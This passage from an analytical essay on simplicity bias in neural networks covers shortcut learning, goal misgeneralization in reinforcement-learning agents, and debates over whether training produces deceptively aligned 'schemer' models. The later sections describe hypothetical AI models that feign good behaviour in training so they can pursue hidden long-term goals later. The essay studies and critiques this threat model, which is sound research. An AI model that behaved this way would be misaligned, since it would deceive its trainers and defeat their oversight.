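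In the time series, a 1 marks a value above the series average. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones is common because any steady growth produces it. A string of ones with a single zero in the middle has the same complexity score but was about 1,000 times rarer, because it requires one sharp dip in an otherwise high series. In three of the four maps, strings with more switches between 0 and 1 were rarer than other strings of the same complexity. Parity may be improbable for a similar reason, since its output changes whenever any one input bit changes. Random neural networks also favour functions whose outputs change little with their inputs.

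Alaskandarani and Dingle cite the seven-input networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues as another map with simple but improbable outputs. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) calls a large number of such outputs a signature of simplicity bias in maps that are not universal computers.

### Larger and brighter features

Networks rely more on a feature when experimenters increase its scale, draw it larger or make it brighter, as Hermann and colleagues and Dragutinović and colleagues found. These changes hardly affect the length of the rule. If an experimenter multiplies all the colour values by 64, a program for the colour rule only has to divide by 64 first. For any reversible change to the input,

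|K(rule after the change) − K(rule before it)| ≤ K(change) + constant

if K(change) includes the instructions for undoing the change. Multiplying by 64 and dividing by 64 have the same limit, so the formula gives no reason to expect them to have opposite effects. For the networks they do, since enlarging a feature makes a network rely on it more and shrinking it makes the network rely on it less.

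The number of linear pieces does not predict this either, because moving a threshold does not change that number. The feature-level claim predicts this case correctly only if "simplest" means easiest to extract.

The prior does change, as we saw with the single unit with random weights. The table gives each rule's probability and −log₂ of that probability, which is the number of fair coin tosses that would all come up heads with the same probability.

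| Scale of colour | P(colour rule) | −log₂ P | P(shape rule) | −log₂ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.0 bits | 12.5% | 3.0 bits |
| 3 | 19.9% | 2.3 bits | 5.1% | 4.3 bits |
| 64 | 24.8% | 2.0 bits | 0.25% | 8.7 bits |

At a scale of 64, the colour rule is about 100 times as likely as the shape rule, although the two rules are still about equally short. An object's size has a similar effect. If n pixels have the same value and each has its own random weight, the typical size of their combined contribution grows with √n. A square three times as wide has nine times as many pixels, so it acts like a feature at three times the scale.

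### Measuring complexity by −log₂ P(f)

The table suggests a reply on behalf of the function-level claim. A neural network is not a universal computer, so perhaps we should measure complexity on the network's own scale:

C(f) = −log₂ P(f)

C(f) is a kind of description length, because the most efficient code for functions with probabilities P(f) gives f a codeword about C(f) bits long. Levin's coding theorem implies that, for a universal computer, C(f) would differ from K(f) by at most a constant. For a network, C(f) depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how the features appear in the input.

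The new scale accounts well for the effects of making features larger or brighter. Enlarging colour in the single unit makes the colour rule simpler and the shape rule more complex, and networks also shift towards the colour rule. The scale may also account for parity, if random networks rarely compute that function.

For the noisy slabs, the reply holds only if C(slab rule) is more than about 1,500 to 3,700 bits, depending on the network. This is plausible. The smallest network has about 5,200 weights, and if computing a slab rule restricted each of them to half its usual range, on average, the total would be about 5,200 bits. But Shah and colleagues did not measure how often random networks compute slab rules.

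The reply risks making the function-level claim true by definition. If "simple" means "probable under random weights", then "random networks favour simple functions" means only that random networks often compute the functions they often compute. The bound on P(f) then holds exactly, with a = 1 and b = 0, for every possible network. Even a network that usually computed noisy, irregular functions would count as biased towards simplicity.

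One way to avoid this is to measure complexity without using P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for seven-input functions, using Lempel-Ziv complexity and other measures. They also sampled weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The estimated probability of each set of labels correlated closely with its critical sample ratio, another measure of complexity. These comparisons could have failed, so their results are evidence about networks. But on a measure independent of P(f), such as program length, rules like parity can again be both simple and improbable.

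The other way is to keep −log₂ P(f) as the scale, estimate it only from random weights, and use it to predict what trained networks do. The claim can then be wrong, because training might favour functions that random weights rarely produce. Mingard and colleagues successfully predicted the complexity of trained networks' functions in this way, which supports the claim that training roughly follows the prior. Calling the probable functions "simple" adds nothing to that prediction.

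The reply becomes circular if the estimate of P(f) comes from the choices it is supposed to explain. Scimeca and colleagues' basin widths come close to being circular, because they measure which cue a network follows after training on images where all the cues match. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each feature separately, but they tested a prediction about how easily networks learn each feature, not how often random weights compute it.

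Experiments could test both open cases directly. For the noisy slabs, one could give the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network the same 40,000 examples and see how it labels new ambiguous ones. If it did no better than chance, the prior alone could explain why the slabs are neglected. If it used the slabs, the cause would more likely lie in gradient descent. For parity, one could count how often small random networks compute it when their weights are drawn from a bell curve and when they are 1 or −1. Abbe and colleagues' theorems don't give these frequencies because they are about what training finds.

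The table gives the verdict of each sense in the three cases.

| Case | Feature-level claim | Function-level claim, using K | Function-level claim, using −log₂ P(f) | What networks do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy linear feature and 49 slabs | use the linear feature | learn a slab rule, the shorter function | depends on how rarely random networks compute slab rules, which is unknown | use the linear feature and memorize labels |
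| Parity of all the input bits | a complex feature, so use an easier one if available | easy to learn, if short rules are | probably hard, but unmeasured | provably fail from bell-curve weights, succeed from weights of 1 and −1 |
| A feature made larger or brighter | rely on it more if "simple" means easy to extract, no change if it means few linear pieces | almost no change | rely on it more, at least in the single unit | rely on it more |

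## Are the two senses confused in arguments about generalization?

Researchers credit simplicity bias with making neural networks accurate on new data, and they also blame it for errors on new data. These claims are mostly compatible, because the accuracy is on the training distribution and most of the errors blamed on the bias are outside it, so a single bias could cause both. The exception is the noisy slab experiment, where networks did worse than they could have on the training distribution itself. The conflict there comes from using "simplicity bias" to mean both a preference for simple features and a preference for simple functions.

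### From short functions to accurate ones

The case for the credit is a counting argument. As before, a function that gets a fraction ε of all inputs wrong fits n random training examples with a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). At most 2ᵏ functions have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them has an error above ε and still fits every example is at most

2ᵏ × e^(−εn)

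This is tiny when n is large compared with k. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the result for all description lengths at once. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a function of k bits that fits all n examples satisfies

error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

A learner that always picks the shortest function that fits its examples never picks one longer than the target, the function that gives the correct labels. If the target takes 1,000 bits to describe, 100,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 1% with 99% confidence.

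The argument works only if the target has a short description. A learner can fit any n yes-or-no labels by memorizing them, which takes about n bits, but the formula then guarantees only that the error is at most about 69%, which is worse than guessing.

The counting doesn't require the functions to be simple in the everyday sense. Mingard and colleagues make this point about "Occam's Razor", a paper by Blumer and colleagues that proved a similar result. Someone could list a thousand very complicated functions before seeing the data and give each a ten-bit name. Any function on the list that fitted the data would have the same guarantee as a simple function with a ten-bit description. The list would be useless in practice, because the target function would almost certainly not be on it. So the argument again needs the premise that the functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple.

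"Simple" also has to mean the same thing for the network and for the target. Mingard and colleagues report that networks can do worse than chance on unseen inputs when the target is parity. They present this as part of the trade-off for doing well on simple targets, since no learner can beat chance on average over all targets. But parity has a very short program, so a network's bias can work against a target that is simple in Kolmogorov's sense.

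The bound on P(f) does not show that trained networks meet the requirements of this argument, because it limits the probability of each complex function separately, not their total probability, and it does not describe the effects of training. The claim that training finds simpler interpolants than it might have found needs separate evidence.

People sometimes combine the claim that trained networks favour simple interpolants with the finding that training picks each interpolant about as often as random sampling would. If both are true, random sampling must also favour simple interpolants, so the preference comes from the architecture and the starting weights rather than the optimiser. This is a valid argument about where the preference comes from, but it can't show that trained networks have the preference, because it assumes they do.

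Before training, P(K), the total probability of functions at each level of complexity, was nearly flat even in the more strongly biased of Mingard and colleagues' networks. That network learned simple functions from simple targets largely because few complex functions are both reasonably probable and close enough to the target to fit the examples.

Gradient descent acts on weights, not on functions. Two networks that compute the same function can still have different gradients, so further training can take them to different functions. For this reason, some people prefer to describe deep learning as a search for short programs, where the program is the computation that the weights carry out. This may describe training better, but the accuracy guarantee applies to the learned function, whatever program computes it.

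### Is one general preference enough?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that one general preference for simplicity could work in many fields. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to suggest that each kind of problem needs a learner with its own specialised bias. They reply that the theorem averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which are complex, while real problems tend to be simple. As evidence, they report that networks designed for images can compress datasets from unrelated fields, and that even language models with random weights are more likely to generate simple sequences.

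In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends combining a very flexible set of functions with a soft preference for the simpler ones. The learner then favors simple functions but can still use a complex one if the data require it.

The counting argument explains why this flexibility requires little extra data. In an example from Yang and colleagues, replacing a specialised set of functions with a general one a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length of a description. By the formula above, keeping the error to at most 1% then requires about 1,400 more examples.

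A general preference for simplicity may be enough for networks to generalize at all, but other biases may also matter. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases well beyond simplicity. All these arguments are about accuracy on the distribution from which the training examples were drawn.

### Inputs that training does not cover

The guarantee limits the average error over the training distribution, so it allows a network to fail completely on rare inputs. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 4,795 images (about 1.2%) show waterbirds on land. A network with an average error of 1.9%, like the one Kirichenko and colleagues tested, could misclassify every waterbird on land.

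The guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur in training. In the two-bit case, all four rules that fit the red squares and blue circles have zero error on the training distribution, however they classify red circles.

Learners that don't prefer simple rules share this weakness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that whichever of several matching cues a network adopts, an adversary can choose a test that depends on another. A network that preferred complex cues would fail whenever colour was the core feature. No learner can be right about both tests without information from outside the training set.

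Yang and colleagues use one sense of simplicity to explain both successful and failed generalization. They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the target on the training set but has a shorter description than the target. In one example, the task is to recognize strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four bits, and only 01 and 0011 are correct. A list of these two strings can be shorter than a program that counts and compares, but the list rejects 000111 and every longer correct string. This shortcut is simple as a whole function, even though it is a lookup table rather than a rule built on an easy feature.

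They also trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model used chain of thought, writing all its working in a single long text with access to all of it. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a separate text with access only to that text. The working in the training examples was at most 595 tokens (the models' units of text) long. The table gives accuracy on the final answer.

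| Length of the working, compared with the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| more than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Within the training range, the two models were equally good. On much longer problems, the chain-of-thought model did little better than guessing one of ten digits.

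To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about shortcuts in the surrounding text. If the shortest rule for a model that reads everything is shorter than any rule that needs only the current subproblem, then that shortest rule must change its answer to some familiar subproblem when the surrounding text is missing. Otherwise it could be applied to the subproblem alone, which would make it a rule that needs only the subproblem, and no such rule is that short.

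The experiment fits this account but does not confirm every part of it. Nobody measured the description length of the rules that the models learned, and a transformer can fail on long texts for other reasons, such as positions that were absent from its training data. The theorem also applies to a learner that picks the shortest rule, which gradient descent may not do.

A preference for short programs can even help outside the training distribution. Suppose a network has to copy numbers written in binary but sees only odd numbers in training, so the last bit is always 1. The shortest program that fits is "print the input", which also works for even numbers. But a single-layer network whose weights start at zero gets every even number wrong. Its output unit for the last bit must always output 1 in training, so training raises the unit's constant term and all its weights. When the input is even,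 the last input bit adds nothing to the score, but the constant term alone keeps the score above zero, so the unit still outputs 1.

In this case, the network fails because it lacks a preference for the shortest program. A bias toward simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense can cause an error on new inputs only if the shortcut has a shorter program than the intended rule. For most shortcuts in photographs and text, nobody has measured whether the shortcut's program is shorter.

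### Do the papers confuse the two senses?

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test conditions. Reliance on shortcuts may look harmless, they say, because networks do well on many tasks, but it becomes a problem when the shortcut stops predicting the label. They also raise a fairness concern, because the simple cue may be something like skin colour, which a network should not use even if it predicts the label. Their step from simple functions to simple cues lacks strong evidence, but they argue for it openly and test it, so it is a hypothesis rather than a confusion.

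*Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives much the same explanation but links the two senses less carefully. It quotes the title of Valle Pérez and colleagues' paper to show that researchers praise the preference for simple cues, but that paper is about whole functions. A remark in brackets connects the two senses by assuming that a preference for simple cues usually leads to simple functions.

This inference goes from cues to functions, the reverse of the one Scimeca and colleagues make. It is reasonable when every cue matches the label perfectly, because a rule that uses one easy cue is then usually short. It can fail when the simple cue is sometimes wrong and the network memorizes the exceptions.

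*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) mixes the two senses with a third. It describes the bias as a tendency to prioritize simple data points, so that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. It then presents the benefits of Occam's razor and the harms that Shah and colleagues found as two views of this tendency. But an example may be easy to learn just because the training set contains many similar ones, even if learning it requires neither a simple feature nor a short function.

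The paper concludes that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for a network than others. A change in the test distribution does not explain this harm. The harm is still compatible with the counting argument, which limits only the average error and so allows the error to be much higher on some groups than on others.

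### The noisy slabs again

The clearest shift from one sense to the other is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Shah and colleagues start from the idea that training procedures such as SGD tend to find simple models, which earlier work had used to explain good generalization. They object that this work leaves simplicity vague and that some of the theory behind it cannot explain why networks are brittle. This theory includes a proof that linear networks trained on separable data converge to the classifier with the largest margin, and such a classifier should be hard to fool with small changes to the input. To explain both the good generalization and the brittleness, they define simplicity for features.

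Replacing a vague term with a precise one is legitimate. The problem is the paper's claim that, "contrary to conventional wisdom", simplicity bias can also hurt generalization on the training distribution. The conventional wisdom was about simple models, and the networks in the noisy slab experiment were not simple, because they had memorized thousands of labels.

The table shows how much this matters by applying the error formula to two functions that fit all 40,000 training examples. It uses the rough lengths from the previous section and a confidence of 99%.

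| Function | Length | Limit on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slab rule | 560 bits | 1.0% | 0% |
| Linear rule with memorized labels | 4,510 bits | 7.8% | about 5% |

A learner that picked the shortest function that fits the training data would have had an error of at most about 1%, while the real networks had errors of 5% to 6%. The networks' results therefore do not contradict the argument that short functions generalize well. If we measure simplicity by program length, the networks did badly because their functions were not simple enough.

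Shah and colleagues suggest instead that earlier work missed the harm because it considered only data where every predictive feature is simple. This is a fair criticism of work that studied only such data. It does not apply to the counting argument, which also covers the slab data and requires only that some short function gives the right labels.

Mingard and colleagues confuse the two senses in the opposite direction, treating evidence about simple features as evidence about simple functions. At the end of a literature review, they describe Shah and colleagues as arguing that networks may be too biased towards simplicity and so miss complex aspects of the data. In their discussion, they also cite the paper to support the claim that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find. Both times, they treat the slab results as evidence about the strength of the bias in P(f). But the networks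 that memorized labels had no difficulty finding complex functions, even though they failed to find a complex feature.

The description fits better when stronger weight decay prevents the memorization. The learned function is then slightly shorter and less accurate than the slab rule, so a preference for short functions could have been too strong in that case.

Mingard and colleagues also call the problem mainly a second-order effect, meaning that it concerns how to improve a network that already generalizes fairly well. They give the example of training with small batches, which can improve accuracy by up to 5%. The drop in accuracy in the main noisy slab experiment is about the same size, so the label is reasonable there. It fits less well for the version in which half of the examples were ambiguous, where ensembles stayed at 75% accuracy although the slabs would have allowed 100%.

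They treat shortcut learning as a separate problem, in which a simpler rule works on the sample data but does poorly in more general settings. Like Scimeca and colleagues, they locate the harm outside the training distribution, which is consistent with crediting the same bias for good results inside it. They still assume that the shortcut is simpler as a whole function, but their experiments do not test this.

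## Are they confused in arguments about the goals a system learns?

Some arguments about artificial agents start from the premises that training favours simple solutions and that some goal G is the simplest one that would earn a high reward in training. The conclusion is that the agent will probably pursue G. G may be harmless, such as running to the right-hand end of a video-game level, or it may lead a powerful system to deceive the people who train it. The argument depends on what "simplest" applies to, and some of its best-known versions define simplicity for one kind of thing and then compare the simplicity of another.

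### Three things that can be simple

The agents in these arguments usually learn by reinforcement learning. An agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, chooses an action, and sometimes gets a number called a reward. Its policy is the function from observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The programmers write the rule that assigns rewards, but they don't write a goal into the network.

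"Simplest" can apply to three things:

- the statement of the goal, such as "reach the coin"
- the whole policy, meaning a program that receives pixels and returns actions
- the feature by which the agent detects success, such as the coin's colour or the wall behind it

The function-level claim is about the second and the feature-level claim is about the third, but neither is directly about the first. "Collect diamonds" takes only two words because the reader already knows what a diamond is, whereas a program that starts from pixels has to contain that knowledge. The *Simplicity-Bias Research Project*, an early-stage project page, makes a related distinction between how complex a property is to express in terms of the input and how complex a mechanism has to be to detect and act on it.

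An invented example shows that the three can rank two goals in opposite orders. Suppose an agent walks through a maze of doors, each with a row of 50 lights. In training, the reward is behind doors that pass two tests: an odd number of lights are on, and at least 30 lights match a fixed pattern made by tossing coins. All other doors fail both tests, so the agent can earn full reward either by opening doors with an odd number of lights on or by opening doors that match the pattern.

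The goal "open odd doors" is very short, while stating the other goal requires writing out the pattern, which takes about 50 bits. Both policies walk through the maze in the same way, and a program that checks for an odd number is also short, so the whole odd-door policy might be 40 bits shorter than the other. If probability fell as 2^(−K), the odd-door policy would be about a trillion times as likely.

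Gradient training would probably produce the other policy, even though its goal takes longer to state. Every light matches the pattern more often on rewarded doors than on the rest, so the network can learn something from each light separately. No single light is as informative about whether the total is odd. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network whose initial weights are normally distributed does no better than guessing at this kind of rule. Their theorem is about learning from labels, but a reward that arrives late and rarely seems unlikely to make the rule easier to learn.

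### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a wrongly learned goal comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored the coin and still ran skilfully to the end of the level.

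Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its goal does not. A low score alone does not establish this, since the agent might just be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the proxy goal, which was never used in training. The results suggested that agents that did badly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy.

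When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the failure became much rarer, and further randomization reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze with a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

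The 2% result is striking next to the noisy slab experiment, where networks ignored the slabs even though the linear feature gave no help on 10% of the examples. This is probably because a coin is not very hard to detect. Agents may have run past it because they didn't need it in training, rather than because they had trouble recognizing it.

To explain why the agents learned to go right, Langosco and colleagues say they expect proxies to be easier to learn, partly because a proxy may depend on features that are simpler or better suited to the network's inductive biases. They cite Valle Pérez and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues. Only the second paper, which is about shortcuts, bears directly on a claim about features, since the first is about whole functions. The claim is also hard to refute, because one can say that a network's inductive biases favoured whatever feature it ends up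 using.

CoinRun can't show which kind of simplicity matters, because all three kinds lead to much the same prediction. Nobody measured any of the three, but "go right" is at least as short as "reach the coin", a policy that ignores the coin doesn't need a coin detector, and the direction is the same in every level.

Langosco and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that a proxy can give feedback more often than the real goal. In another of their games, the agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with one. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A key isn't obviously simpler than a chest in any of the three senses, but the agent has to find a key before every reward.

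A CoinRun agent may not have a single goal. Its network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues examined 950 images and found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall". Anyone who predicts that the agent will learn the simplest goal therefore has to specify whether they mean the actor or the critic.

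The same experiment shows how much a goal can depend on the observer's description. "Move right" and "get to the wall" both fit the agent's behaviour until the experimenters changed the wall. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its path, which requires a prior over possible goals. Observers who give short goals a higher prior will tend to find that agents have short goals.

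### Colour, shape and colour channels

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles the colour and shape problem. They trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The obvious description is that the agent learned to pursue yellow things.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. Most of the first 100 also chose the yellow gem over a red line. But many chose the line when it was green, and all chose the gem when the line was blue. A general preference for colour over shape would not produce this difference.

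The explanation is that the game stores its images as three separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so on a black background, an agent that reads only the green grid can detect the yellow gem and the green line but not the red line. In training, one grid was often enough to find the goal, and which one an agent used was arbitrary. The difference between red and green lines disappeared when the experimenters replaced the textured backgrounds with black. A regression supported this account, though it did not explain every agent's choices.

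Here the third sense of simplicity predicts behaviour better than the first. "Go to yellow things" misdescribes what the agents detected, although it is a short statement. The result also depended on chance. The experimenters trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the levels. Only one agent preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still fully capable. If training always produced the simplest goal, the seed should not matter unless several goals were tied for simplest.

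*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) varied the training more systematically. Each agent learned to reach one of 12 objects, which combined four shapes and three colours, in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour the agents had never pursued.

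Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, although the yellow gem first gave the opposite impression. The cross shape had the most influence and black had the least. The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

To predict these choices from the training history, they built a small model in which each feature has a value and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed target. In the simplest version, where features don't affect one another, each feature's share of the increase is

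s² / (s²_shape + s²_colour)

where s is that feature's salience, a number that Brown and Young fit to the agents' behaviour. The table works out an example with a salience of 2 for shapes, a salience of 1 for colours and a target of 1.

| Training | Value of cross shape | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

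In the last row, black gains only 0.04, because the cross shape already accounts for most of the target. Brown and Young found this effect in the real agents and note that it is consistent with gradient starvation. The agent in the example would still favour a red cross (1.16) over the black cross it was trained on last (1.00). The real agents also kept some of the values from their first stage.

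The full model was extended to 298 agents, some of which had seen distracting objects in training. It used 57 fitted numbers and predicted choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than the individual examples suggest. All the agents had the same architecture and each had a single random seed, so the saliences may not apply elsewhere. The saliences are also inferred from behaviour, and the model does not explain why a cross should be easier to learn than a ring or use any measure of description length.

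### The argument for deceptive alignment

The most influential arguments from simplicity concern much more capable systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the modern form of the worry. It considers systems that search internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside them. This inner objective, or mesa-objective, might differ from the one used in training. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because doing so will let it pursue some other goal later.

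Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training will produce such models by default. He begins with a classifier trained on blue and red shapes and tested with the colours swapped. Networks always follow the colour, he says, because it is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. He then asks the same question about three kinds of model, all of which understand what the trainers want and behave perfectly in training:

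- an internally aligned model, which has the trainers' objective written into it
- a corrigibly aligned model, which has a pointer to whatever the trainers want
- a deceptively aligned model, which has some other long-term goal, such as gold coins

One version of his argument assumes that training finds much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger defines simplicity as the length of the code for the algorithm in the weights, which is close to the length of the whole policy. He then divides the model into three parts:

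length = world model + search procedure + mesa-objective

He argues that all three kinds of model need about the same world model and search procedure, so they differ in length mainly because of how they specify a goal. The first kind has to specify the whole training objective, and the second has to specify exactly where to look for it. Both specifications get longer as the training objective gets more complex. The deceptive model's goal, "gold coins, over the long term", stays the same length, so at some point the deceptive model is the shortest.

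The argument draws a conclusion about whole policies by comparing only the lengths of their goals, which is valid if the other parts are equally long. One objection is that the deceptive model also needs some way to work out what the trainers want. Hubinger answers that it does this while it runs, so the reasoning takes time but needs no extra code. But if the parts shared by both models can already work out what the trainers want, an aligned model needs only a pointer to the result, meaning an instruction to use it. Hubinger replies that such a pointer is hard to get right because there are many near misses, such as "whatever is stored in this computer" or "whatever the person in that chair says". The dispute is therefore about whether the right pointer is longer than a pointer to gold coins plus the instruction to care about them indefinitely, and nobody has measured either length.

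To support the first premise, he cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling would, but this finding does not settle the question. In their image experiments, rules that agree on the training distribution count as one function. Hubinger assumes that his three models behave identically in training, so they would all share one P(f). They differ only in situations where the deceptive model could gain by changing its behaviour, and the experiments contain nothing like that.

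The colour and shape example is evidence about the third sense, how easy a feature is to detect. But in Hubinger's comparison, every model already detects everything it needs, so ease of detection should no longer distinguish between them. "Always" is also too strong, since Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape.

Hubinger acknowledges that a preference for fast computation would count against a deceptive model, which has to do extra reasoning before each action. But he thinks such a preference would make models worse, and cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the highest test error. He treats the number of parameters as a measure of speed, whereas Scimeca and colleagues used it as a measure of complexity. On their reading, the same experiment would show that the simplest networks generalized worst. At least one of these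 readings must be misleading, and Hubinger's argument depends on his own.

In the other version of his argument, the path of training matters. Early in training, the model has rough proxies for what the trainers want. He argues that once the model understands the training process, gradient descent can improve its performance most quickly by turning those proxies into long-term goals, because the model will then behave well for strategic reasons. He calls this a short and simple modification. "Simple" here describes a change to the weights, which is different from all three earlier senses. The claim doesn't depend on the length of the final policy, and supporting it would require evidence about which changes gradient descent makes.

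### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls this kind of deceptive model a "schemer" and gives an argument that appears not to rely on simplicity. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, so, other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which a model can become a schemer in many ways and the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out.

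In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply by arguing, in parody, that training should produce networks that overfit, because networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems, and almost none of them get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is wrong to treat every possibility as equally likely.

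The parody works against an argument that counts functions. But several people replied that one can also count programs or weight settings. Suppose every program of 1,000 bits is equally likely. If a policy needs 900 of those bits to have particular values, the other 100 can be anything, so 2¹⁰⁰ programs compute it. For a policy that needs only 880 fixed bits, there are 2¹²⁰ such programs, about a million times as many. Counted this way, policies that need fewer fixed bits are more common, and the argument predicts that networks generalize. One commenter described the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two forms of the same argument.

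This preserves the form of the argument, but its conclusion now depends on a fact about networks that nobody has established. Schemers are more numerous in this sense only if many weight settings change a model's long-term goal and leave its competence intact. That is easiest to imagine if the goal sits in a separate "goal slot", a phrase Carlsmith uses to describe how some people talk about schemers. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, because specializing the whole network for its task is usually more efficient. The mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun gives their doubt some support. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay is a fallback, because the counting argument fails if one rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, whatever goals turn out to be.

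Belrose and Pope also discuss the simplicity argument directly, and they are right that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short code in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes", then it only means "likely". Measuring complexity by −log₂ P(f) is circular in the same way. Their second parody is weaker. They write that overfitting networks can compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant, so these networks should be simpler than ones that generalize. But an overfitting network also has to store its training answers. Storing the answers to the 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition might take a few hundred. A schemer would get its training answers by reasoning, without such a list, so the parody does not refute the argument about schemers.

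They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This argument relies on yet another measure of simplicity. But any capable language model has to respond to small differences, since adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse the right answer. The preference for smooth functions evidently doesn't prevent networks from learning to do this, so the argument is weaker than it seems.

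The replies disagree about what CoinRun shows. One commenter pointed out that many strange policies would have fitted the 2% of levels with moved coins, yet the agents learned to pursue the coin, presumably because the strange policies were more complicated. Another answered that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme, and that for a model that can scheme, every long-term goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, so varied training levels cannot rule out the bad goals as the moved coins did. Both points seem correct. The 2% result is evidence about agents that act directly on the features they detect, but it is weak evidence about models that behave well for strategic reasons.

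The dispute continues. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) sides with Belrose and Pope and holds that the counting argument provides about zero evidence. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the argument's general form as the claim that if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". A bias in training could be such a reason, so the dispute again depends on what the bias favours.

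### Concepts that a model already has

CoinRun agents start from random weights and have to learn what a coin looks like while they learn to play. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text before it receives any reward. It probably has internal features for honesty, for instructions and for what a user wants, so a goal built on these would be much easier to learn than one built from pixels. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, expects this kind of pretraining to remain an important part of building advanced systems.

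This reply is strong against arguments that use the third sense. Pretraining can make a complicated property easy to detect without changing how long any goal takes to state. In the maze of doors, an agent that had already learned to tell odd rows of lights from even ones could learn either goal about as easily. Crude proxies such as "go right" lose much of their advantage if the alternative is just as easy to detect.

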